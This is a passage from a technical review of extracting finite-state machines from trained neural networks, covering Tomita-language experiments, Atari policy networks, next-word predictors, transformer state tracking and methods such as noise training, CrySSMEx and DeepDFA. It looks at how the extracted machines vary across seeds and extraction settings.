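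The spread may again come partly from a few failed seeds. For aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ with the middle set, LSTMs averaged 90.45% with a standard deviation of 14.22. Nine networks at 95% and one at 50% would give almost exactly these figures.

The second-order networks varied less than the LSTMs. The text puts their standard deviation below 3% in every configuration, but the tables include 3.30 and 3.68. On Dyck-2 with the middle set, however, the best LSTM reached 98.65%, compared with 86.85% for the best second-order network, so someone who can train ten networks and keep the best one may prefer LSTMs, despite their greater variation.

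The size of the seed effect also depends on how the starting weights are drawn, a training setting unrelated to the language or the type of network. On aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ with random rejected strings, the standard deviation for LSTMs was 13.2 points when all weights came from a narrow uniform range, and 0.16 when about a tenth of them started at zero and the rest came from a narrow bell curve. In *Bridging Neural and Symbolic Computation*, a 2025 version of the work, Dave, Kifer and colleagues again conclude that these networks behave more like finite-state machines than like machines with a stack.

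Independent work also found that training succeeds from some seeds and fails from others. *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026) trained several types of network from five seeds each and tested them on strings of 64 symbols. On parity, one version of its complex-valued model scored about 73% on four seeds and 100% on the fifth. The mean was about 78%, a score none of the five networks had, and the standard deviation was 11 points. Ordinary recurrent networks varied by 2 points or less on each of the paper's three tasks.

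In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks to carry out addition, multiplication and the simulation of other programs step by step on a grid of symbols. Instead of relying on test scores, they proved that eight extracted machines take exactly the same actions as the target on every valid input, of any length. They point out that machines with different numbers of states can meet this condition. This does not conflict with the uniqueness of the minimal DFA, because the machines have to match only in situations that a valid input can produce and may differ elsewhere.

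## Game-playing agents and language data, where no correct machine is known

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers trained networks on languages whose rules they knew in advance. No one knows the right state machine for playing Pong or for predicting the next word of a sentence, so researchers have no target machine against which to measure accuracy. They can still measure fidelity, consistency and performance on the task.

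These measures are harder to use here than on test languages. A game score is a loose check, because many different sequences of actions earn the same score. Agreement is also harder to test, because each extraction sorts the game's images into its own set of symbols, whereas two DFAs for a Tomita language read the same 0s and 1s. A researcher would have to feed the same frames to both game machines and count how often they choose the same action.

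### A bottleneck inside a game-playing network

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extracted machines from networks that play Atari video games. At each step, such a network reduces the screen image to a list of features, updates a hidden vector of 32 numbers and chooses an action. The extraction has five steps:

- Record the features and hidden vectors while the trained network plays, with some random actions mixed in for variety.
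- Train two small "bottleneck" networks, one for features and one for hidden vectors. Each squeezes its input into units that can only be −1, 0 or 1, then tries to reconstruct the original.
- Insert both bottlenecks into the game network, so that its features and memory have to pass through them.
- If it now plays worse, fine-tune it to match the original network's action probabilities on recorded games.
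- Run it again and treat each different memory code as a state and each different feature code as an input symbol. Then minimise the resulting Moore machine, whose states carry actions as labels.

Because the quantisation becomes part of a working network, the score directly shows how much it reduces performance. Fine-tuning recovers some of the lost performance, but the state machine then represents the altered network, which may differ from the original.

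Koul and colleagues first tried the method on the Tomita languages, with one GRU per language and bottlenecks of 8 and 16 units. The method found the correct minimal machine in 11 of 14 extractions. For language 5, the same GRU gave a 115-state machine with the 8-unit bottleneck and the correct four-state machine with the 16-unit bottleneck. The smaller bottleneck reduced accuracy from 100% to 96%, so a researcher could have noticed the problem without knowing the correct machine.

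For each Atari game, they trained one network and extracted four machines, using 64 or 128 memory units and 100 or 400 feature units.

| Game | Network's score | Machines' scores | States before minimisation | States after minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 to 383 | 3 or 4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 or 49 | 24 or 33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97 to 100 | 1,173 to 2,621 | 13 or 14 |
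| Breakout | 773 | 377 to 423 | 1,583 to 1,898 | 8 to 11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040 to 1,430 | 1,495 to 1,931 | 6 to 12 |

The machines for Breakout and Space Invaders score much lower than their networks, so they are poor descriptions of them. In Breakout, the player has to press a button to continue after clearing the first board. The network with bottlenecks never presses it, so the game times out. Koul and colleagues blame this on poor reconstruction of rare moments.

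The Bowling machines extracted with 64 and 128 memory units both score 60, the same as the network, but they play differently. Each has only one input symbol, so its actions don't depend on the screen and follow a fixed sequence. The minimal machine has 33 states with 64 memory units and 24 with 128. A repeating sequence has only one minimal machine, so the two sequences must differ, and by the limit of m + n − 2 symbols given earlier, they do so within the first 55 steps. At least one of the machines therefore does not play as the network does.

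All four machines for a game come from the same trained network, so the table shows the effect of the extraction settings but not of training seeds.

### Why the smallest machine is no longer unique

A minimal DFA is unique only if every state has a next state for every symbol. A machine recorded from a game has gaps, because most images never appear in most states. Koul and colleagues and a follow-up study both use a minimisation method designed for such machines, which can fill a gap with whichever next state allows more states to merge.

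For example, three states, p, q and r, might all carry the action "stay". On one image, p leads to a state labelled "left" and r to one labelled "right", but the recordings never show that image in state q. The method can then merge q with p or with r, but must keep p and r separate. Either merge gives a machine of the same size that reproduces every recorded step. If the image later appears in the part of the game that q covered, the machine that merged q with p goes left and the other goes right.

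In the follow-up, *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020), Danesh, Koul and colleagues argue that minimisation hides how these networks work. They count decision points, which are states where the next state depends on the image. The table gives their results for a bottleneck of 32 memory units and 50 feature units, then for one of 64 and 100.

| Game | States before minimisation (decision points) | States after minimisation | Score of the minimal machines |
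|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 383 (0), 384 (2) | 3, 4 | 21, 21 |
| Bowling | 608 (5), 630 (5) | 5, 4 | 60, 60 |
| Boxing | 1,274 (0), 1,097 (0) | 19, 14 | 100, 100 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 (43), 895 (34) | 21, 9 | 3,060, 3,060 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 (102), 1,914 (35) | 30, 11 | 1,820, 1,820 |

Minimisation can enlarge the differences between extractions here, although it removed them in the Tomita experiments. The two Space Invaders machines differ in size by 13% before minimisation and by a factor of almost three after it.

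In Boxing, the machine before minimisation is a single path of 1,274 states in which the image never affects what comes next. Minimisation merges these into 19 states, each of which stands for many different moments in the game. Only the image now distinguishes these moments, so all 19 states become decision points. Someone reading the minimised machine would conclude that the network constantly reacts to the screen, even though the original machine shows no such reaction.

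The two studies also allow a rough comparison of separate networks, because both include bottlenecks of 64 and 100 units, though the network designs differed slightly. The minimal machines have four states in both studies for Pong, 13 and 14 for Boxing, and 33 and 4 for Bowling. The 33-state Bowling machine does not use the screen, whereas the four-state one distinguishes 12 kinds of image. But the four-state machine had 630 states and only five decision points before minimisation, so the two networks may be more alike than their minimal machines are.

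### Removing branches to see whether they matter

Danesh and colleagues simplify the drawing instead of minimising the machine, replacing long unbranched sequences with single arrows. They then test each decision point by removing its branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and sending the machine down the most common branch instead. They leave a branch out if the score is maintained without it.

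In all seven Atari games they studied, this removed every decision point without lowering the score. The Pong network had one decision point of interest, at the start of each round, where it entered one of three loops depending on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. One loop was enough.

Koul and colleagues had concluded that their Pong network needs no memory because each image alone determines the action, whereas the pruned machine for Pong ignores the images and selects each action by the step number. Both descriptions can fit the same way of playing, because these versions of the games are deterministic. The same actions always lead to the same images, so a machine can follow the game by using the images or by counting steps. The score cannot show which method the network uses. Pruning cannot show this either, because it deliberately changes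 the machine's behaviour and only tests whether the score depends on a branch.

The results were different in tasks with random starting conditions. In the pole-balancing task, the unminimised machines had only seven and eight states, and pruning left two decision points in each. In the spacecraft-landing task, the two settings gave minimal machines of 41 and 19 states. The smaller one scored 147, compared with 205 before minimisation. Part of that drop may be chance, but a drop would also be expected if minimisation had filled gaps in the machine wrongly and new episodes reached them. In Atari games with added randomness, different episodes passed through mostly different states, and the method often failed to produce a machine that was easy to analyse.

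Danesh and colleagues repeated the analysis on networks trained with another learning algorithm, R2D2, and could again prune every Atari machine down to a fixed sequence. The minimal machines for Space Invaders had 28 states under the first algorithm and 9 under R2D2. Danesh and colleagues do not report repeating the training with different seeds for either algorithm.

### Many machines from one language network

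In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici extracted state machines from a network that predicts the next word of simple English sentences. The sentences came from an artificial grammar with 30 words and could contain nested clauses, as in "boys that see girl like woman". The network had 1,000 recurrent units with fixed random weights, and training adjusted only the layers that took input from them.

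The extraction algorithm, CrySSMEx, starts with a single state. It repeatedly splits states whose output or next state is ambiguous and merges states that seem equivalent. It stopped after 38 rounds, producing a series of 39 machines from one network. Their outputs were the type of word the network predicted as most likely: a noun, a singular verb, a plural verb, "that" or the end of the sentence.

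The machine after the first round has five states and is easy to read. It shows that the network handles unfamiliar sentences by almost always predicting "that" after a noun, which is grammatical. But the machine does not record whether the noun was singular or plural, so after "that" it chooses between the two kinds of verb at random, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The network itself made no such errors. The next machine has seven states and distinguishes singular from plural nouns.

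Machines from later rounds follow the network more accurately but grow to dozens of states, and Jacobsson and colleagues found them very difficult to read. When several words would be grammatical, the network's exact prediction depends on small details that take many states to describe. Researchers therefore have to choose between accuracy and readability, and those who stop at different rounds will publish different machines.

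Some of the detail comes from the recording and not from the network. The seven-state machine has an unusual transition at the end of a sentence, which Jacobsson and colleagues trace to the last of the 200 sentences they recorded. The algorithm does not take into account that a transition may have occurred only once. As in the game machines, gaps can also make a state seem equivalent to each of two others that are clearly different from each other. The small machines also allow endlessly nested clauses, although every recorded sentence had just one clause beginning with "that".

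The study used one network, so it cannot show whether a different seed, and therefore different random recurrent weights, would have produced the same early, readable machines.

### Word forms and robot arms

Two applications from 2026 use extracted machines as working tools, and neither compares machines from repeated training runs.

*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* extracts transducers, which are state machines that write an output string as they read an input. One task is to produce the right form of a word, such as "runs" from "run". For Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, the extracted transducer has 280 states, while one written by human experts has 30. Each is right on 86.5% of the 111 test words. That leaves 15 errors each, so the two could disagree on as many as 30 words.

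The larger size is not evidence that the network learned something more complicated, because the extraction always started with at least 50 clusters. The published transducer is also the best of many. For most word-form datasets, the search allowed up to 50 training runs with different settings and 100 extractions, and kept the transducer that did best on validation data. The paper does not report how much the rejected machines differed, although the search must have produced the machines needed to compare them.

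Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, extract state machines from recordings of robot arms. They cluster camera images and arm positions into input symbols, summarise each history with a recurrent network, and treat two histories as the same state if their summaries are similar enough. The state machine outputs a rough movement, and a second network corrects it.

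On a peg-insertion task, three ways of encoding the images led to visibly different machines. Pan and colleagues accept this, arguing that the best abstraction is the one that gives the best performance. The robot succeeded in 85.6% of attempts with an encoder from a specially trained expert policy and in 63.2% with a general-purpose image encoder. However, the correcting network can make up for a poor machine, so the success rate is only indirect evidence of the machine's quality.

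The paper also states that the structure is sensitive to the settings. Success was highest at an intermediate similarity threshold, and removing one term from the recurrent network's training objective produced a fragmented machine with many spurious transitions. The success rates have margins such as ±0.6, but the paper does not explain whether these include variation between separate training runs.

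### Transformers that reach the same answers in two ways

Experiments on transformers show that training runs can differ even when a single state machine describes the correct answers. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow the order of three or five objects through a series of rearrangements. With three objects, the correct machine has six states, one for each order.

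The models learned one of two mechanisms:

- In the associative mechanism, each layer combines neighbouring groups of rearrangements, so the stretch it covers doubles from layer to layer.
- In the parity mechanism, early layers work out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. Later layers find the rest by combining groups.

Li and colleagues distinguished the two mechanisms by overwriting parts of a model's internal activity and checking how the answer changed, and by testing what information simple classifiers could extract from each layer. Both appeared even among runs that differed only in the order of the training data.

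On sequences up to about the training length of 100 rearrangements, both kinds of model answer correctly, so learning a state machine from their answers would give the same six-state machine for both. Beyond that length, models with the associative mechanism generally stay correct for longer. Those with the parity mechanism start to get the order wrong but still correctly identify it as odd or even.

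Li and colleagues varied the architecture, size, starting weights and data order (up to 12 orders) to find out what determines which mechanism a model learns. Size made little difference. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the associative and parity mechanisms, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models, another family, tended to learn the associative mechanism if pretrained and the parity mechanism if not. Architecture and starting weights therefore affect how likely a model is to learn each mechanism, but data order can still change which one it learns in a given run.

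Training a model on a preparatory task first can largely remove chance from which mechanism it learns. Models first trained to predict odd or even went on to learn the parity mechanism. Untrained models that first learned to predict the next symbol in documents with topic-like patterns always learned the associative mechanism, while random documents had no effect. Starting with short sequences did not make the outcome consistent either. Of five GPT-2 runs, two learned the associative mechanism and three the parity one.

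*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, a 2026 paper on nested brackets, reports a similar result. A model trained from one extra seed reached comparable accuracy on long-distance matches, but its specialised attention was in a different layer.

In other models, too, the effect of the seed depends on the task and the architecture. In *State Propagation Also Satisfies*, the model that solved parity on only one of five seeds found the exact solution for counting modulo 3 on three of five. Chung and colleagues trained recurrent networks from three seeds on six combinations of task and depth. Networks whose response to a symbol depends on their current state handled sequences of 1,000 symbols on every seed. Most of the linear-update networks that worked on sequences longer than those in training gave results that varied from seed to seed.

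## Methods that make extraction more repeatable

The methods discussed so far include extracting more clusters than the language needs and then minimising, using second-order networks, and starting training from small weights. These help make the extracted machines more consistent, but the extraction still has to find groups of hidden vectors that may overlap or drift. Other methods address this more directly by changing training so that the groups become tight, changing the rule for treating two hidden vectors as one state, or training a state machine in place of an ordinary network.

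To show that a method makes extraction more repeatable, researchers would have to apply it to networks trained from several seeds, minimise the resulting machines and count how many different ones remain. None of the papers below does quite this, and most report accuracy or describe the machine extracted from a single network.

### Adding noise during training

Oliva and Lago-Fernández, in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, add noise to an Elman network while it trains. The update becomes

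h′ = tanh(Ux + Vh + r∘h + b),

where r is a fresh list of random numbers at every step, usually from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The term r∘h multiplies each of these numbers by the previous value of the matching hidden unit.

A unit's output resists noise only where tanh is nearly flat. If the unit's total input is 0, a disturbance of 1 moves the output from 0 to 0.76. If the total input is 4, a disturbance of −1 moves the output only from 0.999 to 0.995. Training therefore pushes the units towards saturation, with outputs close to −1 or 1.

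The training also uses L1 regularisation, a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the weights, which pushes weights towards zero if they contribute little. This pulls units towards an output of 0, where ordinary noise would disturb them most. Scaling the noise by a unit's previous activity avoids this disturbance, because a unit at 0 receives no noise. Each unit ends up either switched off or at one of the two extremes.

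In the network for Tomita's language 3, only four of the 20 hidden units stayed active. Each took one of two values, and eight of the 16 possible patterns occurred. Each observed pattern is a state, so nobody has to choose K or a number of bins. The eight-state machine minimises to the five-state target machine. Oliva and Lago-Fernández also trained networks to add two numbers digit by digit. For numbers in base 4, the network had six active units and 14 patterns, and only one of its units fed back into the recurrent layer, presumably to store the carry. They report that extraction gave a correct machine for every problem they tried.

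They then trained 20 networks per problem on strings of at most 100 symbols and tested them on strings of a million. They show results for two languages, language 3 and the language of strings that start with b and end with a. Average accuracy on both stayed at 100% for the full length. An ordinary LSTM began to fail on language 3 after about 300,000 symbols, and much sooner on the other language.

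The paper gives only average accuracy for the 20 networks. It does not compare how many clusters they formed or which machines they produced, so it omits the main test of repeatability. For language 3, the machines probably minimised to the same form, since none of the 20 networks made an error on the ordinary validation set of 100,000 symbols, divided into many short strings.

The million-symbol strings add less evidence than their length suggests. A random string almost always enters the sink of language 3 within 100 symbols, and after that the network only has to keep rejecting. The other language is a better test of memory, because the network has to store the first symbol until the end of the string. Maass and Sontag's theorem implies that no network can do this reliably forever under constant Gaussian noise. The perfect scores suggest that the noise was off during the test, or too weak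 to matter within a million steps.

The disturbance test described earlier, in which disturbed hidden vectors returned to their clusters, also used these noise-trained networks. It is good evidence that training with noise produces stable states, but not that ordinary networks have them. In networks trained without noise, the outputs of a typical unit spread over the whole range from −1 to 1.

### Building discrete states into the network

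Noise encourages a network to form discrete states, while some other designs impose them. *Learning Finite State Machines with Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks* (Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, 1993) reports that the clusters in second-order networks became unstable on long strings. Its network therefore rounds each hidden value to one of two levels before feeding it back, which removes small errors at every step before they can build up. Because rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, gradient descent can't use its slope, so training uses the slope of a smooth squashing function instead.

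*A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction* (Das and Mozer, 1994) presents a method that clusters the hidden vectors while the network learns. The method treats each hidden vector as a true discrete state plus some error, and the network learns to recover the most probable state.

In *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang and Niepert (2019) give the network a fixed number of learned centres. After each symbol, the network compares its hidden vector with every centre and turns the similarities into probabilities. It then moves to one of the centres, or to an average of them weighted by these probabilities. A temperature setting controls how strongly the nearest centre dominates.

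With designs like these, the researcher limits the number of states before training instead of during extraction. If the limit is too low, the network can't learn the language, and its low accuracy reveals the problem. With ordinary k-means, setting the limit too low produces a wrong machine even if the network has learned the language perfectly.

Even with discrete states, networks trained from two different seeds may learn different languages. For example, a network trained on the parity of strings of up to ten symbols could still learn the machine described earlier that counts 1s modulo 11.

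### Splitting regions by what they do

Researchers who want to describe an existing network cannot retrain it, so they have to improve the extraction. Like Kolen, Frank and Jacobsson (2010), in *Sentence-processing in echo state networks*, object to standard clustering because the distance between two hidden vectors is a poor guide to what the network will do next.

CrySSMEx, the algorithm that produced the 39 machines for simple English sentences, takes this into account. Jacobsson and colleagues describe each round as follows:

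- If the hidden vectors in a region lead to different outputs, label each vector with its output.
- If the outputs agree but some symbol leads to several regions, take the symbol with the most uncertain result and label each vector with the region it reaches.
- Split the region so as to separate vectors with different labels.
- Merge regions that no recorded continuation tells apart.

Suppose the algorithm is applied to the one-unit network with a threshold of 0.6, and splits each region halfway between its average accepting value and its average rejecting value. If the recorded values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, these averages are 0.8 and 0.3, so the first cut falls at 0.55. The rejecting values between 0.55 and 0.6 are still grouped with the accepting values, so the algorithm splits that region again. The next cuts fall at about 0.69, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.5998, closing in on the true threshold,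 whereas most of the boundaries added by using more equal bins would fall elsewhere. Merging can then remove the cuts that make no difference to the network's behaviour.

Jacobsson lists having no parameters as one of the algorithm's new features. It doesn't need a K or random starting centres, so two extractions from the same recording should give the same series of machines. The researcher still chooses which strings to record, how to sort the network's outputs into classes, and when to stop.

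The choice of merging rule also matters when gaps in the recording make one state look equivalent to two others that differ. The original version of CrySSMEx merged two states only if they looked equivalent to exactly the same set of states, while the version for English sentences merges all three. Jacobsson and colleagues warn that under the second rule, a state with no recorded successor could cause every state to merge into one, though this did not happen in their experiments.

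Frank and Jacobsson applied CrySSMEx to two echo state networks with the same architecture. In echo state networks, the recurrent weights keep their random starting values. One network's input weights also stayed random, while the other's were adjusted to the training sentences. Both networks learned next-word prediction from 5,000 sentences, and the extraction used 2,700 sentences that put nouns in unfamiliar roles, such as "men" as the subject.

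The network with adjusted weights generalised much better and produced a small, readable state machine, while the other network had a highly fragmented hidden space and produced a huge one. Since the extraction algorithm was the same for both, this suggests that the difference in size came largely from the networks. The algorithm may exaggerate the difference, though, because its simple splitting method is sensitive to outliers and can create more regions than necessary.

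This comparison tests a change in training, not a change of seed. Frank and Jacobsson note that training the same network design on the same problem can produce a wide range of behaviours. They add that researchers usually avoid statistical studies of many networks because such studies lose the characteristics of each network, which may help explain why so few papers compare seeds.

### Merging the states of a prefix tree

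The prefix-tree method of Merrill and Tsilivis, described earlier, merges prefixes that have the same label and nearly parallel hidden vectors, meaning that the cosine of the angle between the vectors is above 1 − κ. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The threshold κ replaces K as the main setting. For the language of repeated 10s, κ = 0.5 merged too much and left a two-state machine that accepts only the empty string. At κ = 0.4, the machine was correct and almost minimal. A very strict threshold gave a correct machine with many redundant states, which minimisation removed. A strict threshold is therefore safer, for the same reason that too many clusters are safer than too few.

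The order of merging can also change the result. When the method merges one state into another, the combined state keeps the second state's hidden vector. Suppose three states with the same verdict have vectors at angles of 0, 20 and 40 degrees, and κ is 0.1, which allows two states to merge if their vectors are within about 26 degrees of each other. If the first state merges into the second, the combined vector is at 20 degrees and the third state can join it. If the second merges into the first, the combined vector is at 0 degrees and the third state is too far away to merge. Merrill and Tsilivis acknowledge that order can matter, but expect no problem in practice when the threshold is strict enough.

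They also prove when a merger is safe. Suppose the hidden vectors have d entries, and that after scaling to length 1 each lies within a distance ε of its fully saturated version. Two vectors then belong to the same saturated state if their cosine is at least 1 − κ and

√κ < √2 · (1/√d − ε).

Their networks had 100 hidden units, and they normally set κ to 0.01. The guarantee then requires ε to be below about 0.029, so it covers only networks already close to saturation. Training with noise could help networks meet this condition.

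Without saturation, the cosine can miss important differences because it does not depend on vector length. In the one-unit network, all nonzero hidden values point in the same direction, so the method would merge all accepted prefixes into one state and all rejected ones into another, whatever the threshold.

The five runs for each language all used the same trained network, so they measure only how repeatable the extraction is on fixed weights. Using more strings generally helped extraction find the correct machine. About 25 were enough for language 5, but for language 7 the correct machine first appeared with 135 strings and did not appear every time even with 500.

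Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), extend this method to networks that take numbers as input instead of a few fixed symbols. The researcher first divides the possible inputs into classes, such as negative and positive numbers. The method then builds a prefix tree and labels each arrow with an interval, such as "1.4 to 3.39". The interval widens to include each new input of the same class. Each state stores a box that encloses all the hidden vectors recorded there. The method merges two states if they have the same verdict and the centres of their boxes point in nearly the same direction.

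The tree shows when the classes are too coarse. If two sequences pass through the same classes but the network accepts one and rejects the other, the researcher has to refine the classes.

Slimi and colleagues tested the method on the Tomita languages and on versions in which ranges of numbers replace the two symbols.

| Language | States, two symbols | Fidelity, two symbols | States, numbers | Fidelity, numbers |
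|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 100% | 10 | 82% |
| 2 | 5 | 75% | 7 | 63% |
| 3 | 23 | 100% | 16 | 99% |
| 4 | 5 | 100% | 43 | 87% |
| 5 | 7 | 100% | 11 | 88% |
| 6 | 17 | 100% | 9 | 83% |
| 7 | 82 | 82% | 40 | 72% |

The networks themselves were at least 95% accurate. On numbers, the machines mostly erred by rejecting sequences that the network accepted. Slimi and colleagues attribute this to too few recorded sequences (1,000 per language). The boxes may also contribute, because a single unusual hidden vector can stretch a box and move its centre.

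The paper reports one result per language, with no repeat runs on different seeds. The extracted machines may have several next states for the same class of input, and machines of that kind have no unique smallest form. To compare them across seeds, a researcher would first have to convert them into deterministic machines and minimise those.

### Allowing small differences in probability

A network that predicts the next symbol outputs a probability for each possible symbol after each prefix. Two prefixes that should share a state may get 0.701 and 0.698 for the same symbol, and L* would treat them as different states if it compared the numbers exactly. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, therefore adapt L* so that two rows of its table match if their corresponding probabilities differ by no more than a tolerance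 t. The result is a probabilistic DFA, which attaches next-symbol probabilities to each state.

With t = 0.1, the probabilities 0.30 and 0.38 match, and so do 0.38 and 0.46, but 0.30 and 0.46 do not. The algorithm first groups the rows roughly. It then splits any group whose members have different next groups, splits again until every pair within a group matches, and checks the next groups once more. Rounding the probabilities to fixed intervals would avoid these chains of matches, but it could separate two almost equal values that fall on either side of a boundary.

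A tolerance can make machines from different seeds agree if the target's states are far enough apart. Suppose every network's probabilities are within e of the correct ones, and that for any two states of the target, some continuation has probabilities that differ by at least g. A network's probabilities for two prefixes then differ by at most 2e if the prefixes share a state, and by at least g − 2e on some continuation if they don't. Any tolerance that is at least 2e and less than g − 2e therefore separates the states correctly, whatever the seed. With e = 0.02 and g = 0.3, the tolerance can be anything from 0.04 to just under 0.26.

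Weiss and colleagues extracted machines from two-layer LSTMs trained on probabilistic versions of the seven Tomita languages and on three other small machines, with four, five and nine states. All ten extracted machines had the same structure as their targets. The researchers also tested ten languages from SPiCe, a competition in predicting the next symbol whose languages come partly from natural language, software and biology. On seven of these, the extracted machine had between 4,987 and 5,000 states, at or just under the limit of 5,000 prefixes that the researchers had set. Those sizes reflect the limit, so a different limit would presumably give a different machine.

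The tolerance can also have a large effect. For one SPiCe language with 20 symbols, t = 0.1 gave a machine with a single state, whose most likely next symbol differed from the network's in 38% of predictions. With t = 0.05, the machine had 152 states and differed in 9%. Weiss and colleagues also removed two limits on rare strings in the second run, so the tolerance may not explain the whole change. They suggest starting with a large tolerance and reducing it if the algorithm accepts a machine too quickly.

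When extraction stops early, the method fills in the missing transitions with a suitable group chosen arbitrarily, so two runs could differ even with the same settings. The study trained one network per language, so it didn't measure this variation or the effect of training seeds.

### Training the state machine directly

Someone who only wants to learn a DFA from labelled strings doesn't need to train an ordinary network first. A DFA's transitions can be written as one matrix per symbol. Each row stands for a current state and has a 1 in the column of the next state and zeros elsewhere. Umili and Capobianco's *DeepDFA* replaces the ones and zeros with probabilities, which gradient descent can adjust. The model's hidden vector lists the probability of being in each state, and the model multiplies this vector by a symbol's matrix when it reads that symbol.

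The method divides trainable scores by a temperature, then uses a softmax function to turn them into the probabilities in each row. At temperature 1, the scores 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.1, the first probability is above 0.9999, so the row is almost deterministic, like a row in a DFA. After training, the method extracts the machine at a temperature close to zero and minimises it.

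The temperature starts at 1 and falls by 0.1% per epoch, so it only reaches about 0.82 after the maximum of 200 epochs. Most of the sharpening must therefore come from the scores growing further apart. Umili and Capobianco found that the model and the discretised machine already had the same accuracy at temperatures around 0.8.

They trained from five seeds on each Tomita language, and the table gives the average number of states after minimisation, with the standard deviation. This is one of the few direct measurements of variation between seeds.

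| Language | States in the target machine | At most 10 states in training | At most 30 | At most 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 ± 0 | 4.8 ± 0.4 | 4.2 ± 1.1 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 ± 0 | 5.2 ± 0.4 | 5 ± 0 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 | 2 to 4 | all correct, no spread | all correct, no spread | all correct, no spread |

For comparison, they trained LSTMs and GRUs from five seeds and extracted state machines with L*. On language 6, the machines from the best type of network averaged 170.6 states, with a standard deviation of 374.7. Four machines with three states and one with 841 would give almost exactly these figures. The average accuracies would also fit four perfect networks and one that scored about 63% on the validation strings. The instability therefore seems to come from a single seed whose network failed to learn the language.

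On language 3, five of the six network designs produced a five-state machine on every seed. The sixth, a GRU with one layer of 100 units, averaged 285.4 states with a standard deviation of 384, which fits three machines with five states and two with about 706. All the machines extracted from this GRU scored 100% on the test strings, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference in size.

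The test strings were a weak check here. Language 3 had only 20 of them, each 90 symbols long. The DeepDFA machines trained with up to 100 states also scored 100% on these strings, although they were right on only 90.4% of the training strings on average.

The same result qualifies the paper's claim that the trained model and its automaton are identical. Before discretisation, those models were right on 99.3% of the training strings, so extracting the automaton lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points. In most other settings for the Tomita languages, extraction did not lower accuracy.

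On random DFAs, the reported spread understates the variation between runs because Umili and Capobianco kept only the best five of ten runs. Part of the spread also comes from differences among the targets and among their training strings. For targets with 20 states and three symbols, DeepDFA's machines averaged 18.7 ± 1.7 states. An exact solver, which always finds a smallest DFA consistent with the training strings, averaged 18.4 ± 1.1 on the same targets, even though it uses no randomness. When 1% of the training labels were wrong and all ten runs were counted, DeepDFA's average rose to 34.9 ± 10.1 states.

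The method has one main setting, the maximum number of states, and works best when that maximum is high. For a random DFA with 20 states, the best results required a maximum of at least 70.

### Does the machine still describe an ordinary network?

Noise training, built-in discrete states and DeepDFA all make a machine easier to obtain by changing what the researcher trains, so the machine may not describe a network trained in the usual way. For example, a machine extracted from a noise-trained network for language 3 does not show the errors that an ordinary LSTM makes on very long strings.

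How much this matters depends on what the machine is for. Someone who wants rules for a language can use any method that finds them reliably, as Zhou's argument about fidelity implies. Someone who plans to use the discrete network itself also has no problem, because the machine describes that network. But someone who has to check a network already in use can rely only on methods that don't change its weights, such as CrySSMEx, state merging and L* with a tolerance. If two such networks compute different things, a faithful method should give different machines, so more agreement between the machines would not be an improvement.

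Requiring discrete states may also make some tasks harder to learn. Oliva and Lago-Fernández's problems cannot show this, because a small finite machine can recognise each of their languages and add numbers digit by digit. Nested brackets would be a better test. A network with only four active units, each limited to two values, has at most 16 states, which is enough to track two types of bracket to a depth of three but not four. The GRUs and LSTMs that came close to 100% on such languages may depend on hidden values between the extremes.

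A researcher can measure how much a discrete network differs from an ordinary one by running both on the same strings. If they agree on 99% of the strings and the extracted machine matches the discrete network exactly, the machine has 99% fidelity to the ordinary network on strings of that kind. Koul and colleagues ran a rougher version of this test when they compared Breakout scores with and without bottlenecks.
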